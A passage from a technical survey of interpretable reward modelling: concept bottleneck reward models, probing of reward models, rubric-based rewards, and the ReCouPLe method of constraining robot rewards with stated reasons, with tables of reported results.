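Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, introduced the Concept Bottleneck Reward Model (CB-RM). For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward is

r(x, y) = w₁(x)c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x)c₁₀(x, y).

Each c is the answer's score on one of ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The weights depend on the prompt but not on the answer, so safety can count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem. As usual, the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that one is preferred to the other.

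Suppose there are only two concepts. Answer A scores 2 on helpfulness and 1 on safety, and answer B scores 1 and 2.

| Prompt | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Reward of A | Reward of B | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.69 |
| A drug dose | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.27 |

With different weights, the same scores lead to opposite choices, and a developer who disagrees with a choice can check whether a score or a weight caused it.

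Each concept label records which of two answers is better on a given concept. Labelling every pair on all ten concepts is expensive, so CB-RM selects the labels with the highest expected information gain. This is the uncertainty of the model's average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. If two equally plausible versions of the model both give answer A a 50% chance of being more readable, the label can't show which version is right, and the expected gain is zero. If one version gives a 90% chance and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the expected gain is 0.53 bits.

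Laguna and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. Over five runs, concept accuracy rose faster with labels selected by expected information gain than with randomly selected ones. This made the reward easier to interpret, but preference accuracy was comparable across all the selection methods.

No people took part in this experiment. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the researchers generated the preference labels as a linear combination of the same concepts. As in the robot experiments, the true reward was of a kind the model could represent. Surprisingly, more accurate concepts still didn't improve preference accuracy. Laguna and colleagues suggest that noisy or biased feedback made preference accuracy unstable.

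The benefit of concept labels also depended on the underlying language model. The main experiments used embeddings from Llama-2 7B, which is older than UltraFeedback. When the researchers switched to Llama-3-8B, the embeddings already correlated strongly with the concepts, and extra concept labels helped little or not at all. They suspect that Llama-3 saw UltraFeedback in pretraining. But a newer model might represent these qualities better even without having seen the dataset, in which case concept labels would become less useful as language models improve.

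The experiment compared ways of selecting labels, with training and test pairs from the same dataset, so it can't show whether CB-RM generalizes better than an ordinary reward model. Testing that would require training both models on people's own preferences and evaluating them on another dataset. The ordinary model should also be trained on the concept labels, through an auxiliary loss, so that any difference comes from the bottleneck.

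### Looking for the qualities inside reward models

ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, combines scores on 19 objectives and adjusts their weights to the prompt. Laguna and colleagues criticize its repeated concept definitions, the uneven spread of labels across datasets and the lack of any test of the concept scores themselves.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, looked for six qualities inside ArmoRM, whose reward is built from named objectives, and inside a Skywork reward model that produces a single score. For each quality, Nadaf computed a direction from the difference between a model's internal activations on texts with more and less of that quality. Nadaf then measured the cosine between this direction and the one that increases the reward, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. The qualities matched the reward direction less closely in ArmoRM, where no cosine exceeded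 0.080, than in Skywork, where the cosines ranged from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement.

This doesn't show that ArmoRM's objectives have no effect on its reward. The weights on those objectives change with the prompt, so ArmoRM has no single reward direction, and Nadaf used the average of its 19 objective directions. On a prompt where helpfulness gets most of the weight, the reward could align with helpfulness much better than this average does. The Skywork results are also hard to interpret. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, but both had positive cosines with the reward (0.261 and 0.245), so their directions probably share something that neither name describes.

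A concept's direction also depends on which model wrote the texts. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) used identical prompts to have two language models write contrasting texts for six concepts. The two directions for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.667. The cosine was 0.953 for creativity but −0.248 for repetition, where the directions were partly opposite. Directions from two halves of the same model's texts had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99, so random noise can't explain the difference. Eldagla and colleagues warn that the alignments of 0.03 to 0.08 they found in their own reward model may therefore depend on the model that wrote the texts. Nadaf's values for ArmoRM are about the same size.

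They also found that concepts with different names can have nearly the same direction in a model. The directions for eleven named concepts varied about as much as 3.5 independent directions would, and those for "safety" and "values" had a cosine similarity of 0.98. A reward model with eleven named scores may therefore measure far fewer than eleven different things.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze each model and used labelled answers to train classifiers on its internal representation. The classifiers predicted harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. With two classes per quality, they averaged 75.2% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 77.9% and 79.6% on two reward models based on Llama 3.1. Most of what the classifiers detected was apparently present before reward-model training.

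Some of these scores may be close to what guessing would achieve. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, as they would if their classifiers always predicted the more common class. When each quality had three classes, the reward model that averaged 79.6% on the easier test scored 87.3% on harmlessness but only 51.5% on correctness. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with the quality of language models trained against the reward models. However, a classifier can detect a quality in a representation even if the reward doesn't depend on that quality.

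### Qualities as extra inputs or extra targets

Named qualities can also supplement the text instead of replacing it. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four measured features to a model's text embedding: the answer's length, its toxicity score, whether it is a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. Accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points for all ten models they tried. The table shows how each feature affected the best model, which was based on DeBERTa.

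| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 74% |
| Text and length | 75% |
| Text and similarity | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 78% |
| Text and all four features | 83% |

The four features' separate gains add up to 16 points, but using all four together gained 11, so the gains must partly overlap. The features describe text that the model already reads, so they mostly make that information easier to use, although toxicity and similarity scores may add knowledge from other models.

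Oprea and Bâra trained and tested on the same dataset, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. Length and refusal are easy for a person to understand, but both can be spurious cues. The preference for longer answers reversed between Le and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, so a reward model with length as an explicit input could do worse than a text-only model when the dataset changes.

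Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, used the qualities as training targets and tested the model under distribution shift. Their model, SMORM, is one network with two outputs. One is an ordinary reward trained on preference pairs, and the other predicts ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss plus the squared error of the predicted ratings. All the rated answers were already in the preference data, so the model received extra labels but no extra text.

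They compared SMORM with several alternatives, including the text-generation loss that Yang, Ding and colleagues had used to regularize reward models. All the reward models used the same small language model, Gemma-2B. The researchers applied them to prompts from a different dataset, both for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of up to 405 answers. A separate reward model judged the results, and SMORM did best in both tests. With the text-generation loss, the chosen answers got worse as the number of candidates grew. Zhang and colleagues report that this method is sensitive to the weight on the extra loss, so a different weight might have worked better.

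This is a rare comparison between human-readable targets and a regularizer without explanations, and the human-readable targets performed better. SMORM's ordinary reward performed about as well alone as when averaged with the predicted ratings, so the benefit came from sharing a network, and no bottleneck was necessary. Shuffling the ratings between answers would help show whether their meaning mattered. The judge was trained on the dataset that supplied the test prompts, so the results measure agreement with that dataset's preferences.

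### Criteria for one question

A rubric is a list of written criteria for an answer, which a language model usually checks one by one. In the simplest version from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a known pitfall counts for 0.9. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind. An answer that meets the essential and important ones but fails the other two gets 1.7 / 2.9 = 0.59.

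Rubrics can compete with trained reward models on standard benchmarks. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derives rubrics from preference data and gives them to a language-model judge. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, accuracy was 80.9% on RewardBench 2 and 88.3% on RM-Bench. A Skywork reward model trained from Qwen3-8B scored 78.2% and 82.6%. Without the rubrics, the judge would have scored about 74% on RewardBench 2, below the trained model.

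The gap is wider in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human-written rubric. Three reward models that score answers directly were right in 47% to 50% of pairs. One of them, ArmoRM, uses 19 named objectives but was right in only 50.3% of pairs, which is about chance. Judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%, and accuracy was about 27 points higher with human-written rubrics.

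The benchmark's design favours rubrics. The researchers looked for pairs with complex instructions, with reasoning errors, or with a rejected answer that was better formatted, more confident in tone or at least 1.5 times longer. Any reward model that gives higher scores for length or polish will do badly on the last kind of pair, so low scores on this benchmark don't show how ordinary reward models perform on typical unfamiliar tasks. The judges with human-written rubrics also had much more information, because two annotators and a senior reviewer had thought about what each instruction required.

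The comparison between human-written and model-written rubrics is fairer, because the judge stayed the same and the annotators didn't see the answers. The biggest difference was in requirements that an instruction implies but doesn't state. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the user mentions neither.

Rubrics can also guide the training of an ordinary reward model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does this by adding training examples. Its method, CROME, was about as accurate as a rival method, RRM, on the training distribution, but up to 7.0 points more accurate on the edited inputs of reWordBench. One would expect this pattern if the criteria helped the model ignore spurious features. However, Yang, Ding and colleagues' text-generation loss produced a similar pattern without explanations.

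### Who needs to write the rubric

Gunjal and colleagues compared several sources of reward on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 3,500 conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
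| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A language model could write the criteria instead of physicians, provided it had a good reference answer to base them on. The 1.1-point difference between the last two rows is probably too small to matter. In another comparison in the paper, what appears to be the same kind of model-written rubric scored 37.2%.

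Writing out the criteria helped, as a rubric based on the reference answer scored 4.2 points higher than an overall rating from a judge who saw the same answer. Access to the reference answer helped about as much, improving the model-written rubric by 3.9 points. This supports the information version of the claim, because the same expert knowledge helped whether it came as a rubric or as an answer.

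The test may exaggerate the benefit of rubrics, because HealthBench scores answers with physician-written rubrics. But rubric training also helped on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where it beat training on the judge's overall rating by up to a relative 7%. A fixed list of general criteria such as conciseness and correctness, the kind CB-RM uses, worked less well than criteria written for each question. None of these comparisons included a reward model trained on preference pairs.

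In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) tested human-written rubrics on a wider range of tasks. They trained a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on either general or expert-level questions, with rewards from human-written rubrics, rubrics written by OpenAI's o3-mini, or a judge's overall rating. In the table, the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard results are for models trained on the general questions, and the GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K results are for models trained on the expert questions.

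| Test | Before training | Overall rating | Model-written rubrics | Human-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New general questions, rubric score | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| New expert questions, rubric score | 33.6 | 36.7 | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 30.0 | 42.2 | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 26.9 | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 50.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
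| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 34.7 | 34.5 | 36.6 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 79.2 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.9 |

Human-written rubrics led model-written ones by about two points on new questions from the same source, where other human-written rubrics determined the score. Their advantage was less consistent on outside benchmarks. They led by seven points on AlpacaEval, but that lead disappeared after the adjustment for length, which suggests that longer answers produced most of it. On the science and mathematics questions, the difference was less than one point.

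Other experiments also find that model-written rubrics can work well without closely matching experts' rubrics. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model wrote criteria from a reference answer it had put together itself. For two of the three models tested, training on these criteria worked about as well as training on physician-written rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026), however, reports that generated rubrics capture some of the general intent but miss the detailed clinical criteria that experts include.

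Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, narrowed this gap by checking how often example answers passed each criterion and revising the rubric accordingly. The revised rubrics' scores agreed with expert rubrics' scores 9% better than the best competing method's did. Training on the revised rubrics also improved HealthBench performance by 4.5% over training on rubrics from the strongest alternative generator.

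### Missing and misapplied criteria

A rubric can only reward what it mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes an answer that escapes a penalty for a factual error because no criterion covers it, and a wrong answer that passes because a criterion is too vague. Rezaei and colleagues derived a bound for the first problem. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and that the rubric contains only some of them. The error in the average direction of a training update is then at most

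(a constant for the model being trained) × (total weight of the missing criteria).

To find criteria missing from the human-written rubrics, o3-mini compared answers from the model in training with those from an earlier version and turned the differences into new criteria. Adding these to the rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%, the length-adjusted win rate from 28.0% to 30.4%, and GPQA-Diamond accuracy from 36.2% to 38.1%. On these benchmarks, adding machine-written criteria to the human rubrics helped more than replacing machine-written rubrics with human ones.

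A sensible criterion can also produce a wrong label if the judge misreads the answer. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026), a language model records attributes such as whether a prompt asks for actionable steps and whether the answer refuses, and eight fixed rules turn these attributes into a verdict. Anyone can recompute the verdict from the record, but this only confirms that the rules were followed. If the language model misclassifies a harmless request, the rules will consistently reward the wrong answer.

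Training on rubrics can improve generalization but worsen qualities the rubric doesn't measure. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) used different rewards to train language models to give long factual answers. Training on rubrics alone transferred best to outside tests but did worst at keeping answers grounded in evidence. Strict rewards for grounding did the opposite. Only combining rubrics with a softer grounding reward improved on the original model in both respects, for both model families tested.

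## A stated reason as a constraint on a robot's reward

Written reasons can guide a judge, as rubrics do, but they can also constrain a reward model so that its reward must depend on the reason a person gave for a preference. Hwang and colleagues built ReCouPLe, a method that does this for robots, and compared it with an auxiliary loss that uses the same sentences but lets the reward depend on something else. Few other experiments separate the effect of giving a model reasons from the effect of forcing it to use them.

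### Causal confusion

Causal confusion is a model's reliance on spurious features. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for causal confusion in reward learning.

A reward model can misidentify the reward even with a large dataset and a good test score. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 preference pairs for simulated robot tasks. For each task, they then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

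| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score, so the reward was at fault, not the reinforcement learning. In the feeding task, most training paths approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute one, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, Tien and colleagues greatly improved the policy by removing inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint angles. A good stated reason might have a similar effect when nobody knows in advance which inputs to remove.

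Hwang and colleagues designed a simpler case. Two cubes lie on a table, and the robot has to pick up, pull, push or place the larger one. During training, the larger cube is always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the pushing and placing tasks. A reward model can therefore fit every preference in the picking task by favouring red. The test swaps the colours.

### From a sentence to an axis

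ReCouPLe computes the reward as a dot product,

r(τ) = φ(τ) · θ,

where τ is a piece of the robot's trajectory, φ(τ) is the list of numbers that an encoder network produces from it, and θ is the embedding of a task description such as "pick up the larger cube". The embedding comes from T5, a language model that stays fixed, so training changes only the encoder. T5 also turns the reason, "the cube is larger", into a vector ψ. ReCouPLe treats ψ as an axis and splits the trajectory's representation in two:

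φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, the part along the axis,
φ⊥ = φ − φ∥, the part at right angles to it.

Each part contributes to the reward, with r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ, and the two contributions add up to r. Training then combines three losses:

- The reason loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with r∥ in place of the whole reward. It makes the part along the axis predict the preference.
- The consistency loss limits what the other part can contribute. In the strict version of ReCouPLe it is (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))², which is zero only when both options get the same r⊥. The looser version asks for a bigger difference in r∥ than in r⊥, and adds the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the total reward.
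- The ratio penalty applies when r∥ makes up more than a set fraction of the reward's size. It stops the encoder from putting everything on the axis, and leaves room for whatever else the task involves, such as the difference between pushing and picking.

Suppose that ψ = (1, 1) and θ = (2, 0), and that the encoder represents size along ψ and colour perpendicular to it. When the robot picks up a large red cube, φ = (1.5, −0.5). Then φ · ψ = 1 and ‖ψ‖² = 2, so φ∥ = (0.5, 0.5) and φ⊥ = (1, −1). Taking dot products with θ gives r∥ = 1 and r⊥ = 2.

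| Cube picked up | φ | r∥ | r⊥ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Small blue | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large blue | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Small red | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In training, the large red cube scores 3 more than the small blue one, and the ordinary loss is only 0.05, so ordinary training would correct almost nothing. After the swap, the small red cube scores 2 and the large blue one scores 1. The strict consistency loss on the training pair is (2 − 0)² = 4, which pushes the encoder to shrink the contribution of colour. If that contribution reaches zero, the large blue cube scores 1 and the small red one scores 0, and the probability that the large blue cube is preferred rises from 0.27 to 0.73.

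### Why one task is not enough

The example assumed that size lay along the axis, but the data from a single task can't ensure this. The encoder learns from the preferences, and nothing beforehand links the vector for "larger" to a cube's actual size. Suppose the encoder put colour along the axis and ignored size. The large red cube would still get 1 and the small blue one 0. The reason loss would be the same as before, and the consistency loss would be zero. After the swap, the reward would favour the small red cube.

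A second task can separate size from colour. The placing task gives its reason in the same sentence, so the axis is the same, but the larger cube is blue. Colour alone can't rank the cubes correctly along that axis in both tasks. The encoder could still use colour if it also identified the task, perhaps from the target (a sphere for picking, a bin for placing), but size is the simpler rule.

A model trained on both tasks without reasons gets the same evidence, since its preference pairs also include larger red cubes and larger blue ones, and the task descriptions already contain the word "larger". The reason adds a signal that the tasks share one criterion, but any fixed vector could give that signal. The obvious control is therefore to replace ψ with the same random vector for every pair. Hwang and colleagues didn't report this test or one with a false reason such as "the cube is red".

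### Accuracy after the colours swap

All the models predicted preferences well with the training colours, mostly with accuracies above 0.94 on the state inputs. The table gives accuracies after the swap, averaged over three training runs. "State" means the model received each cube's colour, size and position as numbers, and "images" means it received camera pictures.

| Test | One task, no reasons | Several tasks, no reasons | Reasons as auxiliary loss | Strict ReCouPLe | Looser ReCouPLe |
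|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, two tasks: pick | 0.540 | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.820 | 0.633 |
| State, two tasks: place | 0.830 | 0.820 | 0.800 | 0.940 | 0.807 |
| Images, two tasks: pick | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.290 | 0.707 | 0.433 |
| Images, two tasks: push | 0.610 | 0.673 | 0.813 | 0.987 | 0.927 |
| State, average of four tasks | 0.806 | 0.864 | 0.850 | 0.878 | 0.819 |
| Images, average of four tasks | 0.323 | 0.705 | 0.889 | 0.985 | 0.985 |

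With two tasks, strict ReCouPLe raised accuracy from 0.167 to 0.707. At 0.167, the reward model scored the smaller cube higher in five out of six pairs, as a model that relied on colour would.

With four tasks and state inputs, the strict version's advantage over the multi-task model without reasons shrank to about 1.5 points. Its accuracy on the pulling task fell from 0.907 to 0.860, and the looser version did worse on average than the model without reasons. With image inputs, the four-task gain was still 28 points. But training on four tasks instead of one, without any reasons, had raised the average from 0.323 to 0.705. More varied preference pairs helped more here than the reasons did, which fits the information version of the claim.

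The two-cube task also suited the strict consistency loss unusually well. In *Causally Robust Preference Learning with Reasons*, an earlier workshop paper on the same method, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues explain that both trajectories in each pair of the image tests followed the same planned actions. They differed almost only in which cube the robot moved and where it started. The loss assumes that no other difference affects the preference, and the design of the tests makes that assumption nearly correct.

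### The same reason as an auxiliary loss

The auxiliary-loss model adapts Pragmatic Feature Preferences, the method in which people answered questions about each feature of a mushroom. It gives every trajectory a reason score, q = φ · ψ. One loss trains q to be higher for the preferred option, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss trains the total reward.

This is closer to ReCouPLe than it looks. Substituting the formula for φ∥ into r∥ gives

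r∥ = (φ · ψ)(ψ · θ) / ‖ψ‖² = k × q, where k = (ψ · θ) / ‖ψ‖².

The number k depends only on the two fixed sentences. If k is positive, ReCouPLe's reason loss and the auxiliary loss push the encoder in the same direction and differ only in scale. The methods themselves differ in how they treat the rest of the representation. In the worked example, k is 1 and the large red cube leads the small blue one by 1 on the reason score, so the auxiliary loss is already fairly low, at 0.31. The ordinary loss is 0.05. Colour still decides the outcome after the swap, so a model can score the cubes correctly on the stated reason and still have the wrong reward.

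That is roughly what happened with state inputs and two tasks. Accuracy averaged over picking and placing was 0.71 both without reasons and with the auxiliary loss. Hwang and colleagues then removed parts of ReCouPLe to see which mattered.

| Version | Two tasks, training colours | Two tasks, swapped | Four tasks, training colours | Four tasks, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ReCouPLe | 0.995 | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
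| Without the consistency loss | 0.980 | 0.726 | 0.977 | 0.745 |
| Without the consistency loss or ratio penalty | 0.987 | 0.727 | 0.990 | 0.730 |

Removing the consistency loss lowers accuracy after the swap by almost 15 points with two tasks, leaving it within two points of the model without reasons. With four tasks, accuracy falls to 0.745, well below the 0.864 of the model without reasons. Accuracy on the training colours drops by only about two points, so most of the decline is visible only after the swap. Removing the ratio penalty as well makes little further difference.

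Part of the fall may come from errors in r⊥ rather than a return to colour. The reason loss trains only r∥, so without the consistency loss, no term trains r⊥ to agree with the preferences or stay neutral, and its errors could carry into the total reward. A version that kept the ordinary loss on the total reward would separate these explanations. The auxiliary-loss model is close to such a version, and its similar average of 0.71 suggests that a reason without a constraint helped little in this setting, whatever the mechanism.

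The auxiliary loss did much better when the model learned from images. With four tasks, it raised average accuracy from 0.705 to 0.889, about two thirds of the improvement that ReCouPLe achieved. With two tasks, it achieved about a third of ReCouPLe's improvement. Perhaps a reason score helps more when the encoder has to discover size in a picture than when size is one of its inputs, because the extra target helps it learn to represent size. The number of tasks also seems to matter, but the experiments tested only a few combinations.

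The ablation is good evidence that how a model uses a reason can matter more than whether it has one. It doesn't show whether the reason had to be a meaningful sentence, because the consistency loss would force all the tasks to share one direction even if that direction were arbitrary.

### Fewer reasons, other wordings and more pairs

Hwang and colleagues also tried supplying a reason for only some of the 1,000 pairs in each task and training on the rest as usual. Strict ReCouPLe's accuracy on picking was 0.783 with reasons for 25% of pairs, 0.767 with 50% and 0.820 with 100%. The model trained on the same two tasks without reasons scored 0.600. This is encouraging for anyone paying annotators, but the reasons in the 25% condition were 250 copies of one sentence. If each pair had its own reason, leaving out three quarters of the reasons could reduce accuracy much more.

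In another test they replaced the single sentence with 16 paraphrases per task, including "cube is bigger", "red cube is larger" and "smaller cube is not picked". All the paraphrases were true, though some mentioned the misleading colour. The strict version improved slightly, from 0.820 to 0.867 on picking and from 0.940 to 0.967 on placing, while the looser version barely changed. The method therefore doesn't depend on one exact wording.

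The number of preference pairs mattered less than the constraint, at least for picking:

| Pairs per task | No reasons | Auxiliary loss | Strict ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.573 | 0.540 | 0.733 |
| 500 | 0.627 | 0.613 | 0.820 |
| 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.820 |
| 2,000 | 0.693 | 0.760 | 0.913 |

With 200 pairs, strict ReCouPLe did better than the model without reasons with 2,000. The saving was smaller for placing, where ReCouPLe scored 0.747 with 200 pairs and the model without reasons scored 0.760 with 500. This comparison comes close to the control needed to test the information version, but every extra pair had the same confounded colours as the others in its task. A few picking pairs with a large blue cube and a small red one might have helped more than a thousand of these, but Hwang and colleagues didn't add any.

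### Varied reasons and an unseen task

The cube experiments needed only one reason, but in a second set of experiments, on Meta-World (a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks), the reason varied between pairs. Examples include "lifts puck cleanly" and "pushes puck closer to goal". Each task's true reward is a sum of components, and the simulated annotator chose one component as the reason, favoring those that contributed more to the preference. If three components contributed 2, 1 and −1, their probabilities of being chosen would be 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The reasons were therefore mostly right, but occasionally the annotator chose one that had counted against the preferred option.

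After training on three tasks, the models were tested on a fourth, picking up a puck and placing it on a goal. Accuracy was 0.547 without reasons, 0.553 with the auxiliary loss, 0.627 with the looser ReCouPLe and 0.663 with the strict one. The test set had 100 pairs for this task, so each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points from the choice of pairs alone. The improvement is probably real, but a reward model with an accuracy of 0.663 is still weak. Policies trained on the ReCouPLe rewards were nevertheless more successful than those trained on the others, by up to a factor of two according to Hwang and colleagues.

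The workshop paper had reported a different result for the auxiliary loss. Accuracy on the unseen task, pushing, rose from 0.328 without reasons to 0.695 with the auxiliary loss and 0.789 with the looser ReCouPLe, so the auxiliary loss achieved about 80% of the looser ReCouPLe's gain. However, the model without reasons also scored only 0.327 on one of its own training tasks, while a model trained on that task alone scored 0.786. Much of the gain may have come from repairing a failed training run.

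A later test combined varied reasons with a misleading background. For pushing, the preferred trajectories had a blue floor and the others a grey one, and for pushing around a wall the reverse held. When the floors swapped, the multi-task model without reasons scored 0.367 and 0.227 on the two tasks, the strict ReCouPLe 0.713 and 0.760, and the looser one 0.793 and 0.900. This result is more convincing than the one with the cubes, because no single sentence fitted every pair. Hwang and colleagues gave no result for the auxiliary loss here, where it would have been most informative. The reasons were also well suited to resolving this shift, because the misleading colour again reversed between the training tasks and the reasons described what the puck and the robot did, never the floor.

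### Mistaken and vague reasons

No person wrote a reason or stated a preference in any of these experiments. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real rationales may be noisy or costly, but they did not test either problem with people.

*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) did use real reasons, though as an auxiliary loss. People recruited online watched pairs of videos of a robot moving past pedestrians towards a goal. One group of 20 only said which video they preferred, and another 20 could also write why. GPT-4 matched each reason to three features (distance to the goal, distance to people and speed) and classified whether the person approved. The method found the moment in the preferred video where the named feature was highest or lowest, and trained the reward to go up or down there.

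With 400 preferences from each group, the policy trained with reasons settled at a reward of just above 0.8, and the one trained on preferences alone at about 0.6. The policy trained with reasons did better even though participants wrote reasons for only 61% of their preferences and GPT-4 misread some of them. Judged against a human's reading, GPT-4 identified the features correctly 86% of the time, and 12% of the features it reported were ones the participant hadn't mentioned.

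This auxiliary loss may have helped more than the one in the cube experiments because it acts on the reward itself at particular moments, whereas the other trains a separate score. But Holk and colleagues didn't reverse a correlation after training, so their study measures learning from limited feedback, not resistance to causal confusion. They also didn't give the group without reasons extra comparisons to make up for the time the other group spent writing.

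People can also give reasons that have little to do with their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 annotators each make 20 choices between two chatbot answers and justify some of them. For four of those choices, the page asking for a justification showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. The annotators failed to notice 91% of these swaps. Some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected, some described the answer they had actually chosen, and others wrote something too vague to trace to either. Justifications written after unnoticed swaps were indistinguishable in length and timing from those for unswapped choices.

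The deception caused these mismatches, so the 91% isn't an error rate for ordinary annotation. In the study by Morris and colleagues, people's ratings of what influenced their choices of homes tracked their actual choices fairly well. Still, specific and fluent wording is poor evidence that a reason drove the choice. ReCouPLe is more vulnerable to wrong reasons than an auxiliary loss is. If an annotator names the wrong property, the reason loss makes that property predict the preference, and the strict consistency loss removes the influence of everything else, including the property that mattered.

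A softer constraint might limit the damage, as the penalty in *Masked IRL* did when a language model misjudged which parts of the state mattered. *Masked IRL* also tested vague instructions that left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). Using the demonstrations, a language model recovered the intended instruction 76% of the time. On unseen preferences, a reward model trained with the penalty and the clarified instructions picked the better trajectory 21% more often than one that took the vague instruction as an input.

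However, a program wrote those vague instructions, and each concerned a single feature. The robot also had demonstrations to check them against, and a demonstration provides much more information than a choice between two options. In a comparable test of ReCouPLe, researchers would collect reasons from people who don't know which feature matters, replace a growing share of them with false ones, and record the share at which the constrained reward becomes worse than one trained without reasons.

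## Training language-model judges on experts' written reasons

The ReCouPLe experiments used no human-written reasons, but people have written reasons for tens of thousands of preferences between chatbot answers. A generative reward model, or judge, can learn from these reasons directly because it writes its own before giving a verdict. Developers often reward a judge only for reaching the right verdict. This outcome-only training leaves the reasons unchecked, and a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) also rewarded judges for giving the same reasons as human experts.

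### What the annotators wrote

The reasons come from HelpSteer3, the dataset on which Le and colleagues trained reward models before testing them elsewhere. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 6,400 annotators compared pairs of answers without help from language models. Three to five people independently judged which answer in each pair was better and by how much, and justified their choice in one or two sentences. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. Annotators also wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback on each answer, which was used in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) to train models that criticize and edit answers.

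Some of the annotators were experts only in a loose sense. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. But 46% of the pairs are general conversations, which had no such requirement.

The Qwen team used GPT-5 to turn the comments on each pair into a list of reasons, each making one specific point. They prompted it to merge duplicates, delete vague or conflicting remarks, and keep only those about problems and errors. The reasons therefore come from human comments that GPT-5 filtered. The researchers checked 93 of the lists and found them faithful to the comments. For testing, they set aside 1,000 pairs with three to seven reasons each.

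### One advertisement, two judges

To score a judge, another language model compares its reasons with the experts'. The Qwen team calls this procedure MetaJudge. A possible match gets 1 if it makes the same point with the same evidence, and 0 if it is missing, contradictory or too vague. MetaJudge then matches the two lists one to one, choosing the matches with the highest total score:

rationale consistency = average of (total matching score / number of expert reasons).

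The one-to-one rule prevents a broad reason such as "B follows the instructions better" from getting credit for matching several expert reasons. In tests, every judge also has to give the same number of reasons, so none can do well just by listing more.

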